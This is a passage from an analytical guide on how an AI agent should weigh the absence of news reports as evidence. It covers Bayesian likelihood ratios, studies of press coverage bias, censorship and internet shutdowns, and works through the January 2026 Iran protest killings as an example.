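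Suppose an agent would eventually find a report of a fatal factory fire 80% of the time, and that half of those reports appear within six hours, half of the rest in the next six, and so on. One hour after the fire, only about 11% of the reports are out, so d is about 0.09 and silence lowers a 50% belief to 48%. After six hours, d is 0.4 and the belief falls to 37.5%. It falls to 20% after a day and 17% after two days, which is almost as low as it will go. Users often ask about an event within the first hour, when silence is the weakest evidence against it.

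These numbers depend on more than the median delay. If half the reports appear within six hours but many of the others take weeks because they depend on a court case or an inspector's findings, two days of silence is weaker evidence than calculated here. Waiting also cannot make up for a low chance that the event will be reported at all. In the cut-off village, the probability would stay at about 49% after two days or two months, unless somebody got out and told a reporter.

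An agent that searches after one hour and again after two days should use only the second search's likelihood ratio rather than multiply the two, because the second search covers everything the first could have found.

### Complete lists and expected news

In *Nonfallacious Arguments from Ignorance*, Walton (1992) defended some arguments that a claim is false because nobody has shown it to be true, a form of argument that logicians have long called a fallacy. He compared them with a rule that computer scientists use for databases, which treats whatever the database cannot prove as false. In his example, if the timetable for the 13:00 train from London King's Cross to Newcastle does not list Hatfield among the stops, a passenger can infer that the train does not stop there.

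Walton's condition, epistemic closure, amounts to complete coverage. When it holds and the agent reads the list correctly, d is 1 and silence proves the claim false. But a programmer can apply the database rule to any database, complete or not. If a program treats a half-finished list of factory fires as complete, it will classify real fires missing from the list as certain not to have happened.

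The philosopher Sanford Goldberg considered people who follow the news instead of consulting a list. They often reason, in the words of his title, *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). He thinks a fan can reasonably take the absence of news as a sign that a team has not traded its star player. His newspaper article *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage* describes a friend who confidently denied that extreme world poverty had fallen over two decades, reasoning that he would have heard about it. Poverty had fallen, but the news had given the decline relatively little attention.

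According to Goldberg, this reasoning is relatively safe if the facts are easy to observe, if reporters are competent and able to publish, and if the person would come across their reports during a normal day. These assumptions correspond closely to the links in the chain. The last assumption needs changing for an agent, which comes across nothing unless it searches. This can be an advantage, because one search for poverty statistics would have corrected Goldberg's friend, who relied on what happened to reach him.

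Catherine Hundleby argues in *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure* that Goldberg's condition is a special case of Walton's. For an agent, the two conditions differ mainly in the evidence available for them. A publisher's description of a register may show that it is complete, but no similar document shows that the press would have covered a particular fire.

*There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* objects that some arguments from ignorance are good even where closure need not hold. Criminal courts seem to be an example, since they acquit when the prosecution fails to prove guilt, although guilty people often leave too little evidence to convict them. But a court is deciding what to do, and it can acquit a defendant without thinking they are probably innocent. An editor can likewise refuse to print an unconfirmed report without thinking it false.

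### How people judge negative evidence

Psychologists have tested whether people reason roughly as Bayes' theorem recommends. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argue that textbook examples of this fallacy are weak rather than unsound. "Ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't" is weak because our tests would be bad at detecting ghosts and because ghosts were improbable to begin with. "This drug is safe because nobody has found side effects" can be strong if researchers have looked properly. In their experiment, people found such arguments more convincing when they rested on 50 tests than on one.

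In *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) followed this up by asking 73 students and staff at Cardiff University to read short dialogues and rate how convinced a character should be, from 0 to 10. The reliability of the source mattered far more than whether the argument was positive or negative. Arguments from a reliable source averaged 5.58 and those from an unreliable one 3.21, while positive arguments averaged 4.53 and negative ones 4.27.

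Confirmation is usually stronger evidence than silence, though. Suppose a search finds confirmation for 70% of true claims and seems to confirm 5% of false ones. If a claim was 50% likely to be true before the search, a confirmation makes it 93% likely to be true, but silence makes it only 76% likely to be false. Silence is the stronger evidence when a search rarely fails to confirm true claims but often seems to confirm false ones, as it might for a popular rumour.

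In a second experiment, 72 students judged inferences from a newspaper archive, a library catalogue, a train timetable and hospital notes. How convincing they found each kind of inference depended on the source. They were more convinced that a book was on the shelf when the catalogue did not list it as missing (6.16) than that it was not there when the catalogue did not list it as present (4.0). Perhaps they assumed that a catalogue marks the books on loan. What a source's silence means depends on what the source normally records. If an airport lists only cancelled flights, a flight missing from the list is probably running.

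These ratings are evidence of what people find convincing, which can differ from what they should find convincing. Hahn and colleagues use them to check whether the theory fits common intuitions, and it mostly does.

### When nobody denies the claim either

An agent that finds no confirmation of a claim has often found no denial either, and it should count both. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, prove that failing to find a good argument for a hypothesis can lower its probability. Roughly, this holds if someone is unsure how many good arguments for it exist, and if the existence of more would make the hypothesis more likely and the failure to find one less likely. They also raise the objection that someone is being selective if they count this failure but ignore that they found no good argument against the hypothesis either.

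Suppose a rumour of a killing has spread widely online. If it is true, the agent has an 80% chance of finding confirmation, and if it is false, the agent has a 60% chance of finding a denial from the police or a fact-checker. For simplicity, suppose that nobody confirms a false claim or denies a true one. The agent will then find neither 20% of the time if the rumour is true and 40% of the time if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.5, which lowers a 50% belief in the rumour to 33%. An agent that ignored the missing denial would use a ratio of 0.2 and lower its belief to 17%.

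For most small events, the lack of a denial makes little difference. People don't deny a factory fire they haven't heard of, so the absence of a denial is no evidence that the fire happened.

### The objection that the numbers are guesses

The figures for the coup and the village are guesses, so Lange's doubt that anyone could know such probabilities applies here too. Milstead replies that a historian can use a range from the strongest reasonable value to the weakest. For example, he estimates a chance of 0.8 to 0.95 that Papias would have noticed whether Christians treated the Gospels of Luke and John as authoritative.

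A range for d is often enough. If an agent can say only that d is between 0.6 and 0.95 for the coup, silence lowers a 50% belief to between 5% and 29%, so the coup is unlikely across the whole range. If d is between 0.01 and 0.25 for the killing, the result is between 43% and 50%, and the agent should leave the question open. For the factory fire, an agent that doesn't know whether the town has a newspaper might put d between 0.2 and 0.8, which gives a result between 17% and 44%. That range is too wide to be much use.

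The reply is weakest when the agent is nearly certain that it would have found a report. It is hard to tell whether d is 0.95 or 0.99, but silence is five times as strong as evidence if d is 0.99. If other evidence had already made a claim 95% likely, silence would lower that probability to 49% if d is 0.95 and to 16% if d is 0.99. A person or model that guesses d badly may also choose too narrow a range for it. Studies of news coverage and of search engines can replace some of the guesses with measured rates.

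Wallach discusses a related worry from the philosopher Michael Strevens, who thinks evidence is not objective enough for science if scientists would disagree about the assumptions behind its likelihood ratio. Wallach answers that archaeologists largely agree about how much a settlement leaves behind, so their arguments from absence are reasonably objective. An agent can likewise expect agreement about how much reporting a coup in a capital would produce, but not about how much the killing in the village would.

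Brewer thinks weak arguments from absence are useful even when nobody can expect to find much. The geologist Robert Stern argued that the present episode of plate tectonics began no more than about a billion years ago, partly because certain rocks that form when plates collide are missing from earlier periods. His critics reply that erosion or a hotter Earth may have destroyed the older rocks, or that such rocks did not form under earlier conditions. Brewer says geologists should treat the absence as evidence because doing so leads them to investigate these explanations. This is a good reason to investigate, but it does not make Stern's conclusion more probable. Similarly, the agent checking the factory fire has a wide range for d because it does not know whether the town has a newspaper, which it can look up.

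## Events that the press does not cover

An agent can often measure the chance that the press reports an event. If an army, a disaster agency or someone else outside journalism keeps a list of events, a researcher can count how many of them appeared in the news. Studies have found coverage ranging from 4% of droughts on American television to nearly all severe floods in a collection of news in 80 languages. Governments and armed groups suppress some reports, but many events go unreported even though nobody is hiding them.

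### Few reporters on the ground

An outlet can report an event only if a journalist hears about it. Weidmann (2015), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, compared military records of almost every insurgent attack in Afghanistan with international news reports. Attacks in areas with mobile phone coverage were more likely to be reported, probably because witnesses there could call a journalist.

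Weidmann was responding to Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach, who had found that phone coverage increased violence in Africa. He argued that much of this effect came from better reporting, because the effect was smaller for deadlier attacks, which reach the news with or without phones. Hollenbach and Pierskalla replied that in their own tests the effect held at every level of severity, as Razakason, Racek and colleagues (2026) recount in *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data*. Both sides accept that the press tends to miss small attacks in unconnected areas and to report large ones almost anywhere, which matters more to an agent than the dispute about phones and violence.

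Reporters also hear about far more events than they publish. For *Expanding the Coverage of Conflict Event Datasets* (2023), Shaver, Kazis-Taylor and colleagues hired seven freelance journalists in five countries to log every incident of political violence or unrest they learned about. They compared the logs with ACLED, a database of conflict events that relies heavily on news reports. In Pakistan, two journalists logged 184 incidents in a month, and ACLED lacked between 61% and 76% of them. Many were attacks in Balochistan, a remote province with poor communications and strict army control. ACLED also lacked 62% to 69% of the 31 incidents logged in Zimbabwe and 37% to 53% of the 19 logged in South Africa.

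These samples are small, and an incident missing from ACLED may still have appeared in a local newspaper, so the figures don't measure the chance that the press reports an incident. But the journalists' logs were incomplete too. One journalist said that victims in remote rural areas often told nobody what had happened.

### What editors choose to publish

Editors select stories by criteria that researchers call news values. Journalists told Shaver and colleagues that an attack is much less likely to become a story if nobody dies, and that the international news agencies give more weight to American and other Western victims. Several said that outlets seldom write about a protest unless thousands of people take part, although photographers and video crews may cover one with only fifteen. In one month of the Associated Press's coverage plans, 25 of 65 protests and similar events were due to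 get photographs or video but no article, so the only text published about a small protest may be a caption.

Editors also prefer new kinds of events. A reporter who had covered Burkina Faso said that attacks killing six or ten soldiers no longer made international headlines because they happened so regularly. In such a country, the prior probability of an attack is high, but the chance that the press reports it is low. An agent that treats a lack of coverage as strong evidence against an attack will therefore wrongly deny attacks most often in the places where they are most common.

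In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) measured editors' preferences across 5,212 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. They took the disasters from EM-DAT, an international database of disasters that killed at least ten people, affected at least a hundred, or led to a state of emergency or a call for international help. For each disaster, they searched an archive of US network evening news from two days before the event to 40 days after it.

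The networks covered about 10% of the disasters. The share was 33% for earthquakes, 9% for floods, 4% for droughts and 2% for epidemics. A disaster with ten times as many deaths was about ten percentage points more likely to be covered, while one with ten times as many people injured, homeless or otherwise affected was about three points more likely.

In Eisensee and Strömberg's results, a drought must kill about 2,400 people for every person killed by a volcano to have the same chance of coverage. The introduction to their paper gives the drought figure as 40,000, which is roughly their result for food shortages. Both ratios come from extending a statistical model to death tolls that few disasters reach, so the simple shares are a safer guide.

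American television before 2002 is a narrow and dated sample, but Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a similar pattern in foreign coverage by 466 news sources in 123 countries since 2016. Floods and droughts received less attention than earthquakes, and coverage was strongly related to the number of deaths.

### Competing stories

In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people, and the US networks did not cover it. On the same day a pupil shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, the networks had covered an Indian storm that killed 250.

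Two storms are weak evidence, so Eisensee and Strömberg also looked at disasters during the Olympic Games, whose dates are unrelated to how severe a disaster is. The networks were about five percentage points less likely to cover a disaster that happened during the Games, a large drop given that they covered only about one in ten overall. The chance of coverage also fell by about four points when the day's top three stories took up an extra 2.4 minutes of the broadcast.

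The effect is probably smaller online, because a website has more room than a half-hour broadcast, but a small newsroom still has a limited number of reporters. If a minor event supposedly happened on the day of a national election, an agent should somewhat lower its estimate of the chance that the press would have reported it.

### Distance and language

The US networks covered 18% of the disasters in Europe but only 4% of those in Africa. After adjusting for the type of disaster and the number of people affected, Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that an African disaster needed about 45 times as many deaths to have the same chance of coverage as a European one.

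German newspapers also miss many distant events. Madureira, Niekler and de Brito (2026), in *The Course of News Events*, took 2,014 landslide disasters from EM-DAT and looked for German coverage of landslides in the same country that began between one day before the event and five days after it. They found coverage for 851 of the disasters, or 42%. The true share is probably lower, because coverage of a different landslide in the same country would also have counted.

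*How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands* (2026) finds that German news over-reports landslides in Southern and Western Europe and under-reports those in South-Eastern Asia, compared with the EM-DAT database. Part of this difference may arise because EM-DAT leaves out most small landslides, while German editors may well cover small ones in countries their readers visit.

An event too distant for the German press may still be local news in another language. Google researchers used the company's Gemini model to identify floods in news in 80 languages. *Introducing Groundsource* (Zlydenko, Mayo and Cohen, 2026) reports that the resulting dataset contains 85% to 100% of the severe floods that an alert system run by the United Nations and the European Commission recorded from 2020 to 2026. The difference from the German figure can't be attributed to language alone, since the hazards and their severity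 also differ. Some of the matches may also be accidental, because a manual review found that only 60% of the extracted events had both the right place and the right time. Even so, most severe floods evidently reach the news somewhere.

The press also covers many small floods. *A new global dataset on geo-hydrological hazards and their impacts* (Valkenborg, Dewitte and Smets, 2026) lists 21,411 floods from 2017 to 2024, extracted from online news in 58 languages. EM-DAT lists 1,089 flood disasters for the same years. Including landslides and flash floods, the dataset has about 32,700 events, 30,810 of them with no reported deaths. The total is probably too high. A reviewer of *Unravelling information on impactful geo-hydrological hazard events with HazMiner* (2026), which describes the method, pointed out that about four in ten of the passages the method classified as relevant were not.

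The coverage is also very uneven. *A multilingual tool for the documentation of impactful geo-hydrological hazards* (Valkenborg, Dewitte and Smets, 2025) presented an earlier version, in which the United States had 1.8 times as many events as the entire Southern Hemisphere, despite having less than half the population. Differences in weather and terrain may explain some of this, but the articles also came from GDELT, which monitors online news. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) notes that GDELT is biased towards English and under-indexes local-language reporting on conflicts in sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia.

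An agent should therefore not assume that an event was unlikely to be reported just because a database contains little news in the local language. Where people get local news mainly from the radio, a station may broadcast a report in the local language that never appears as text.

### Outlets that closed or never went online

A news desert is a place without a local news outlet. In 2025 Northwestern University's Medill journalism school counted 213 such counties in the United States. When a local newspaper closes, national outlets also lose a source of stories, so they probably become less likely to report events there.

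If the newspaper in the factory town closed in 2022 and its archive is still online, finding no report of a fire in 2019 is stronger evidence that there was no fire than finding no report of a fire last Tuesday. A newspaper that has only ever appeared in print may report every fatal fire, but an agent can't read it. In that case the agent can suggest that the user call the newspaper or visit the local library.

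Older events generally have less coverage online. Zlydenko and colleagues found that the number of floods in their dataset rose with the amount of digitised news, and the data are densest from 2020 onwards. If an agent uses recent floods to estimate how likely a flood is to be reported, it should not apply that estimate to a flood from 2003.

The press also covers thinly populated areas less. Google Research's *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* describes a model trained on these news reports that makes predictions only for areas with more than 100 people per square kilometre, because news is denser there. When the developers checked a sample of the model's alerts, they found that many apparent false alarms were real floods missing from the news data.

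### Estimating what is on no list

To measure the chance that the press reports an event, a researcher needs a list of events that happened, and such lists are incomplete too. *Ranking the wrong places* (2026) compared Italy's register of flood damage with satellite images. The register had an entry for the province in only 22.5% of the cases where satellites detected water during an event. Some of that water may have done no damage, but the study concludes that the register under-reports flood damage.

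Satellites miss floods as well. *EuroFlood* (2026) searched a satellite archive for 397 documented European floods and found matches for 50.9% of them. When the researchers shuffled the dates, 35.5% still matched by chance. If a flood that the archive missed has a 35.5% chance of an accidental match, the archive captured about 24% of the floods.

Multiple systems estimation uses the overlap between incomplete lists to estimate how many events are on none of them. Suppose newspapers name 60 people killed in a conflict, a human rights group names 50, and 30 people are on both lists. The newspapers therefore named 30 of the 50 people on the group's list, or 60%. If they also named 60% of all victims, the total is 100. The two lists together name 80 different people, so about 20 victims are on neither. In general, the estimated total is the length of the first list times the length of the second,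 divided by the number of names on both.

The 60% is also an estimate of the chance that the newspapers report a death. Both estimates assume that being on one list doesn't make a victim more likely to be on the other, which is often false. Suppose 50 people died in towns and 50 in villages, and each list includes 80% of the town deaths but only 20% of the village deaths.

| | Towns | Villages | Both together |
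|---|---|---|---|
| Actual deaths | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Deaths on each list | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Deaths on both lists | 32 | 2 | 34 |
| Estimated deaths | 50 | 50 | 74 |

Separate estimates for towns and villages are correct, but a single estimate misses about a quarter of the deaths. It also puts the chance that newspapers report a death at 68% (34 of 50), when it is really 50%. If two lists have opposite biases, they overlap too little and the estimated total is too high. Razakason and colleagues describe a study of Guatemala by Christian Davenport and Patrick Ball, in which newspapers over-represented urban killings and interviews with witnesses over-represented rural ones. With three or more lists, statisticians can estimate and correct for some of these biases.

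Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission used the method to study the country's internal conflict of 1980 to 2000. It had records of about 24,000 people killed or disappeared, from its own interviews, the national ombudsman and human rights organisations. From the overlaps, it estimated in 2003 that about 69,000 people had died (range 61,000 to 78,000). The economist Silvio Rendon disputed this in 2019 and estimated the total at about 48,000. The commission had estimated the number of people killed by the Shining Path, a Maoist insurgent group, indirectly, because few of them appeared on any list but its own. On either estimate, at least half of the deaths were missing from every list, although several organisations had been collecting names for years.

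### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is a set of past events that resemble the one in question. An agent, or the people who build it, can use one to estimate the reporting chance:

1. Find a list of comparable events that does not depend on the press.
2. Search for news of each event as thoroughly as possible, including in local languages and archives.
3. Note how long after each event the first report appeared.
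4. Take the share of events that the press had reported after the same amount of time as has passed since the supposed event.

The first and hardest step in estimating how often the press reports a kind of event is finding a list of those events that wasn't compiled from the news. *Uneven Coverage of Natural Disasters in Wikipedia* (2020) draws on several lists of floods, including EM-DAT, the Dartmouth Flood Observatory and FloodList. FloodList's staff collect news about floods, so nearly every flood on their list has been in the news, and an agent that used it would estimate that the press reports nearly 100% of floods. The Dartmouth list is better because it also draws on governments, instruments and satellites. River gauges, hospital records and death registers don't depend on journalists at all.

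Even an independent list tends to leave out obscure events, which the press is also likely to miss, so the estimate of press coverage is too high. Another error lowers the estimate. An agent only receives claims that somebody has made, and a person who makes a true claim often got it from a witness. An event that somebody witnessed is more likely to reach a journalist than a typical event on a river gauge's record.

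The class should match the claim in the number of deaths, the type of event and the country, and preferably in how remote the place is. But each added condition leaves fewer events to count. The number of deaths is usually a good condition to start with, since nearly all the studies find that it affects coverage.

For the third step, Razakason and colleagues measured how quickly African events enter ACLED by downloading the database every week for almost a year. More than half of the events appeared within two weeks and about 84% within 20 weeks. For one week in June 2024, the database listed 445 events at the end of that month and 870 by December. ACLED's staff cause some of this delay, so the press is presumably faster. On US television, the first story about a disaster usually came within days. Deadlier events entered ACLED sooner. Delays also differed between countries, with reports from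 Sudan concentrated in the first five weeks and reports from Cameroon most likely to arrive around week 13. An agent should therefore measure delays in the country it is asking about, if it can.

### A flood in a rural district

Suppose a user asks whether a flood killed two people in a rural district ten days ago, and the agent has searched and found nothing. The numbers in this example are invented.

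The national disaster agency's records, which come from river gauges and local officials, list 40 floods in similar districts over the past five years that killed between one and five people. A thorough search finds news reports of 14 of them, but only ten were reported within ten days, so the reporting chance is 10 in 40, or 25%. With so few floods, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 40%.

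The agent then runs its ordinary search for the ten floods that the press reported within ten days, using only pages published in that time, and finds eight. Its search recall is therefore about 80%. If the claim is true, the chance of finding a report is the 25% chance that the press reported the flood times 80%, or 20%. If the claim was 50% likely before the search, finding nothing lowers that to 44%. Varying the reporting chance over its plausible range gives results between 40% and 47%, so the agent should leave the question open.

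The agent could have got the 20% directly by running its ordinary search on all 40 floods and finding eight. It must not multiply this figure by its search recall, because the 20% already accounts for the reports that its search missed.

Now suppose the user had heard that the flood killed thirty people. The agency lists 12 floods with about that many deaths, and the press reported 11 of them within ten days. With the same search recall, the agent would have a 73% chance of finding a report, and finding nothing would lower a 50% belief to 21%. The agent could then tell the user that a flood that deadly probably did not happen, but that a less deadly one may have.

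## Censorship, internet shutdowns and frightened witnesses

Some events go unreported because editors overlook them, and others because someone stops the report. Suppression is harder for an agent to allow for than neglect, because the press mostly neglects small events while governments try hardest to hide large ones. If an agent estimates the chance of an event being reported using data from ordinary weeks, its estimate can be far too high for a week when the police are shooting at protesters.

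### Which step each method breaks

Each method of suppression breaks the chain between a witness and the agent at a particular step.

| Method | What fails | Where evidence may survive |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting down the internet | Witnesses cannot tell anyone far away | Satellite connections, travellers, videos uploaded later |
| Expelling reporters or refusing permits | Fewer people who can publish see the event | Residents' videos, exile media |
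| Threatening or prosecuting witnesses | People who saw the event keep quiet | Anonymous interviews, relatives abroad |
| Banning a story | Local outlets do not publish it | Foreign and exile media |
| Self-censorship | Editors drop the story without an order | Outlets with less to lose |
| Deleting posts and pages | The report does not stay online | Archived copies |
| Falsifying records | The agent does not recognise the event | Medical files, photographs, families' accounts |

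Foreign media in Iran need permission from the culture ministry, according to a photo caption in Rad's *Iran Executes Protest Detainees as Death Sentences Mount* (2026), so reporters could lose that permission even over a story that nobody has banned. After security forces killed protesters in January 2026, relatives living abroad told the Kurdistan Human Rights Network (KHRN) that they and their families in Iran had received threats for speaking to the media. KHRN (2026) describes one case in which a single interview led to death threats both abroad and in Iran.

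The same group's *Kurdish citizens killed in protests across Iran* (2026) reports that some families had to accept a false cause of death, such as a fall, before the authorities would release a body. An agent that retrieved the death certificate could easily be misled, because an official record would seem to contradict the claim that the person was killed in a protest.

### What Chinese censors delete

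Researchers can study deleted posts only if someone saved copies before the deletion. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts downloaded millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before the censors could remove them, then compared the posts that disappeared with those that stayed up.

The researchers concluded that the censors' main aim was to stop people from acting together, not to silence criticism. They compared the share of posts deleted during sudden bursts of posts on a subject with the share deleted at other times. According to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship, the share rose by an average of 27 percentage points for events that might lead to collective action, such as protests, but fell by 1 point for policies and 4 points for other news.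 During collective-action events, censors deleted about 80% of posts, whether they criticised or supported the state, compared with about 10% on other topics. The 80% is higher than the average rise would suggest, presumably because it covers only some of the events.

Later work has questioned how much criticism censors tolerate. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, point to policies on which the government had invited comments. Censors who leave up criticism the government asked for may still delete criticism it did not want. *Dilemma of Criticism* also cites research by Qiuqing Tai, who concluded that the Communist Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. The finding that censors target collective action has held up better than the finding that they tolerate criticism. The original data are now about fifteen years old.

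An agent that searches Chinese social media for a protest and finds nothing has learned little. Deleted posts don't establish what happened either. Censors removed posts on both sides, so a deletion suggests that the subject was sensitive, not that the post was true.

### How often governments cut the internet

The digital rights group Access Now and its partners count internet shutdowns each year. Their latest report, *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), lists at least 313 in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024. Myanmar had 95 and India 65. The count includes blocks on single platforms as well as complete blackouts.

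The number of recorded shutdowns depends heavily on the counting rules. Access Now counts 11 shutdowns in 2025 that were meant to stop cheating in exams, while the Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) counts 59. Access Now treats each exam period as one shutdown, however many times the authorities cut the connection. The six shutdowns it counts for Iraq cover 36 nationwide disruptions and 16 in the Kurdistan region.

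In the Internet Society's data, about 71% of internet shutdowns lasted a day or less and 95% ended within 30 days. A short shutdown may only delay the news. During a five-day blackout in Tanzania in October and November 2025, residents filmed the police crackdown, and activists got some of the videos out in small batches and used the rest as evidence afterwards. An agent that finds nothing during a shutdown should search again after the connection returns and reports have had time to appear. But blocks on particular platforms that are still in force have typically lasted more than 900 days.

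An agent also shouldn't wait for a government to announce a shutdown. Governments acknowledged only a third of the shutdowns during protests in 2025, excluding those in India, where the law requires the authorities to publish their orders. Groups that measure internet traffic are a better source, although they can have trouble distinguishing a deliberate shutdown from a power failure or a damaged cable.

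### Iran, January 2026

Protests over the economy began in Tehran's bazaar on 28 December 2025 and spread to every province. The authorities cut the internet across the country at about 22:00 on 8 January. Suppose a user asked an agent the next day whether security forces had killed thousands of protesters.

The best evidence available that day was Iran Human Rights' *Internet Blackout Amid Growing Iran Protests* (2026). The Norway-based group had verified at least 51 deaths since the protests began and was checking reports of dozens more. It cited the monitoring organisation NetBlocks, which had measured the blackout as covering 99% of Iran's internet, and noted that security forces had killed hundreds of people during the last comparable blackout, in November 2019.

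The agent should have concluded that security forces had killed dozens of people, and that it could not yet tell whether they had killed thousands. Even if they had killed thousands, confirmation was very unlikely to have reached the web within a day. If the chance of that was 5%, finding no confirmation would have lowered the probability of thousands of killings only from 20% to 19%. The precedent of 2019 was a reason for a higher prior than usual.

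Over the next week, evidence began to get out through people leaving Iran, phone calls and satellite connections, according to Iran Human Rights' *New Evidence of Systematic Killings and Violent Suppression* (2026). In *Iran's Internet Blackout Concealing Atrocities* (2026), published on 12 January, Human Rights Watch called reports of large-scale killings credible, and its researchers were checking videos from morgues and hospitals. The next day, Iran Human Rights' *At Least 734 Protesters Killed in Iran* (2026) gave 734 deaths as a verified minimum, based on information from fewer than half the provinces and fewer than 10% of hospitals.

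One day later, the group's minimum had risen fivefold to 3,428. Iran Human Rights' *At Least 3,428 Protesters Killed in Iran* (2026) attributes almost all of these deaths to 8–12 January. The count rose because the group had reached sources in the health ministry who knew how many deaths officials had registered. During a shutdown, a verified count depends on what information its compilers can get, so an agent should not treat it as an estimate of the total.

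By 16 January, Human Rights Watch (2026) had interviewed 21 people, including witnesses and medical staff, and media reports quoted Iranian officials admitting thousands of deaths. At that point, the agent should have told the user that security forces had very probably killed thousands of people. It should have left open whether the death toll was as high as 12,000, a figure from the exile television channel Iran International that nobody else had verified.

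The official death toll, released on 21 January, was 3,117, according to the German broadcaster DW. The government wanted the toll to look small, so its figure is good evidence for a minimum number of deaths, but it is poor evidence about who caused them, because officials blamed terrorists for most of the violence. To establish who was responsible, the agent had to rely on witnesses, videos and later investigations. It could have answered yes by September, when the UN's fact-finding mission concluded that security forces had killed people on a massive scale in every province (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026).

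The death toll is still uncertain. The president's office published 2,986 names, according to Nessuno tocchi Caino's *Iran releases names of 2,986 killed in unrest* (2026). Ava Today's *HRANA publishes the names of more than seven thousand people killed* (2026) reports that HRANA, a human rights news agency based in the United States, published 7,007 names in February. Iran Human Rights followed in September with more than 4,200 names. Gooya News (2026) adds that, according to the group, the president's list omits 47 people whose names had appeared on local officials' lists or in state media. The official list is therefore incomplete, and an agent must not treat a missing name as evidence that the person is alive.

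### When silence suggests suppression

In January 2025 Myanmar's military was bombing towns near Tamu, in the north-west of the country, and its local forces cut phone and internet services there. An aid worker quoted by Rosson and Anthonio said that people had learned to go to their shelters as soon as the mobile signal dropped, because an air strike usually followed. They had good reason to treat the loss of signal as evidence of an attack, since the two had occurred together before.

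An agent can reason similarly if posts from a busy city suddenly stop, but it has to know how much people there normally post, because silence is normal in a village where nobody posts. It also needs to consider how often posts stop for other reasons. Only 70 of the 313 shutdowns in 2025 coincided with documented killings, torture or other grave abuses. The true number is probably higher, because shutdowns hide abuses, but many shutdowns clearly have nothing to do with massacres.

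Suppose a government cuts the internet during 60% of the protests it suppresses with mass killing and 10% of other protests. A shutdown is then six times as likely during a protest with mass killing as during one without, so it raises an estimated 5% probability of mass killing to 24%. The agent should take the possibility seriously and look for other evidence, but a massacre is still unlikely. In a country that cuts the internet for every school exam, a shutdown during exam week is not evidence of a massacre.

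A deleted page is also ambiguous, since publishers remove false stories as well as true ones. Many deletions on one subject within a few hours are better evidence of censorship. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* describes how posts about the artist Ai Weiwei surged and censorship rose sharply after the Chinese authorities arrested him in April 2011. An agent that finds such a pattern should look for archived copies to check what the deleted pages reported.

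### Silence as a conflict between motives

An official who doesn't deny an accusation may be in a similar position to the politician who ignored a question about tax reforms in the experiment by Young and colleagues. In their model, such silence comes from a conflict between wanting people to believe something and having reasons to be accurate, such as a penalty for lying. A source that believes what it wants to say will say it. Otherwise, it lies if accuracy matters little to it and stays silent if accuracy matters a lot. A source that knows nothing may also stay silent.

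A government that can lie without penalty would deny a killing whether or not it had happened, so its silence probably has a cause unrelated to whether the killing happened, such as a policy of not commenting. An official's failure to deny a killing is better evidence that it happened when the official would face consequences if reporters or a court exposed a lie.

The model is incomplete. In a second study, 185 participants judged what it meant when an employee stayed silent after being asked whether a colleague had committed misconduct. When the employee was the colleague's enemy, the silence made participants more confident that the colleague was innocent, as predicted. But this effect was stronger when the employee knew less and when the question came up at a party instead of an official enquiry, the opposite of the prediction. The researchers suspect that participants also expected loyalty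 among colleagues. A programming error lost some of the data, but the result is still a useful reminder that people keep quiet for many reasons.

Fear can explain a witness's silence. A doctor who refuses to tell a reporter whether the hospital received bodies may be afraid to talk to reporters about anything, in which case the refusal is not evidence either way. But if doctors there can safely say that nobody died, and usually do when it is true, the refusal suggests that somebody did.

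### The objection that censorship can excuse any claim

Censorship can explain why a search finds no confirmation of a claim, but that explanation alone doesn't make the claim more likely. It brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1, so the silence counts less against the claim, but the claim still needs support from somewhere else. The censorship needs evidence too, because someone who believes a false claim can explain every failed search by saying that the evidence was censored. Network measurements can show whether the internet was working, and a claim that a city was completely offline is wrong if thousands of people there were posting normally.

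Suppression seldom removes every trace of a large event. Suppose evidence of a massacre of 2,000 people would have a 90% chance of emerging within six months, even under heavy censorship. If an agent initially considers the claim 50% likely and a thorough search after six months finds nothing, it should lower its estimate to 9%. If the claim is that police shot one man, the chance of evidence emerging might be only 10%, and the estimate should fall only to 47%. Censorship is therefore a less plausible explanation for missing evidence when the claim is large, and it becomes less plausible with time.

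Hospitals and morgues are often the best place to look, because someone has to treat the wounded and deal with the bodies. *Widespread Killing of Protesters in Isfahan*, by Iran Human Rights, cites medical sources whose estimates for five hospitals add up to between 750 and 1,070 deaths. Two other sources said the city's forensic office had registered 1,600 or more. The group had not independently verified these figures, but they came from different institutions and were similar in scale. Security forces also raided hospitals and took the files of more than 500 patients, so such records can disappear.

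Burials can leave records too, although the authorities can hide graves. i24NEWS's *Iran is trying to erase memory of January protest victims, US says* (2026) reports that the US State Department accused Iran of burying victims in unmarked graves. The United States had been at war with Iran that year, so an agent should look for confirmation from families or investigators.

Satellites can photograph places that reporters cannot reach. After a paramilitary force captured the Sudanese city of El Fasher in October 2025, researchers at Yale University found objects consistent with human bodies in satellite images. Such images can also reveal burned villages and new mass graves, but they are much less likely to show a shooting in a crowded street at night.

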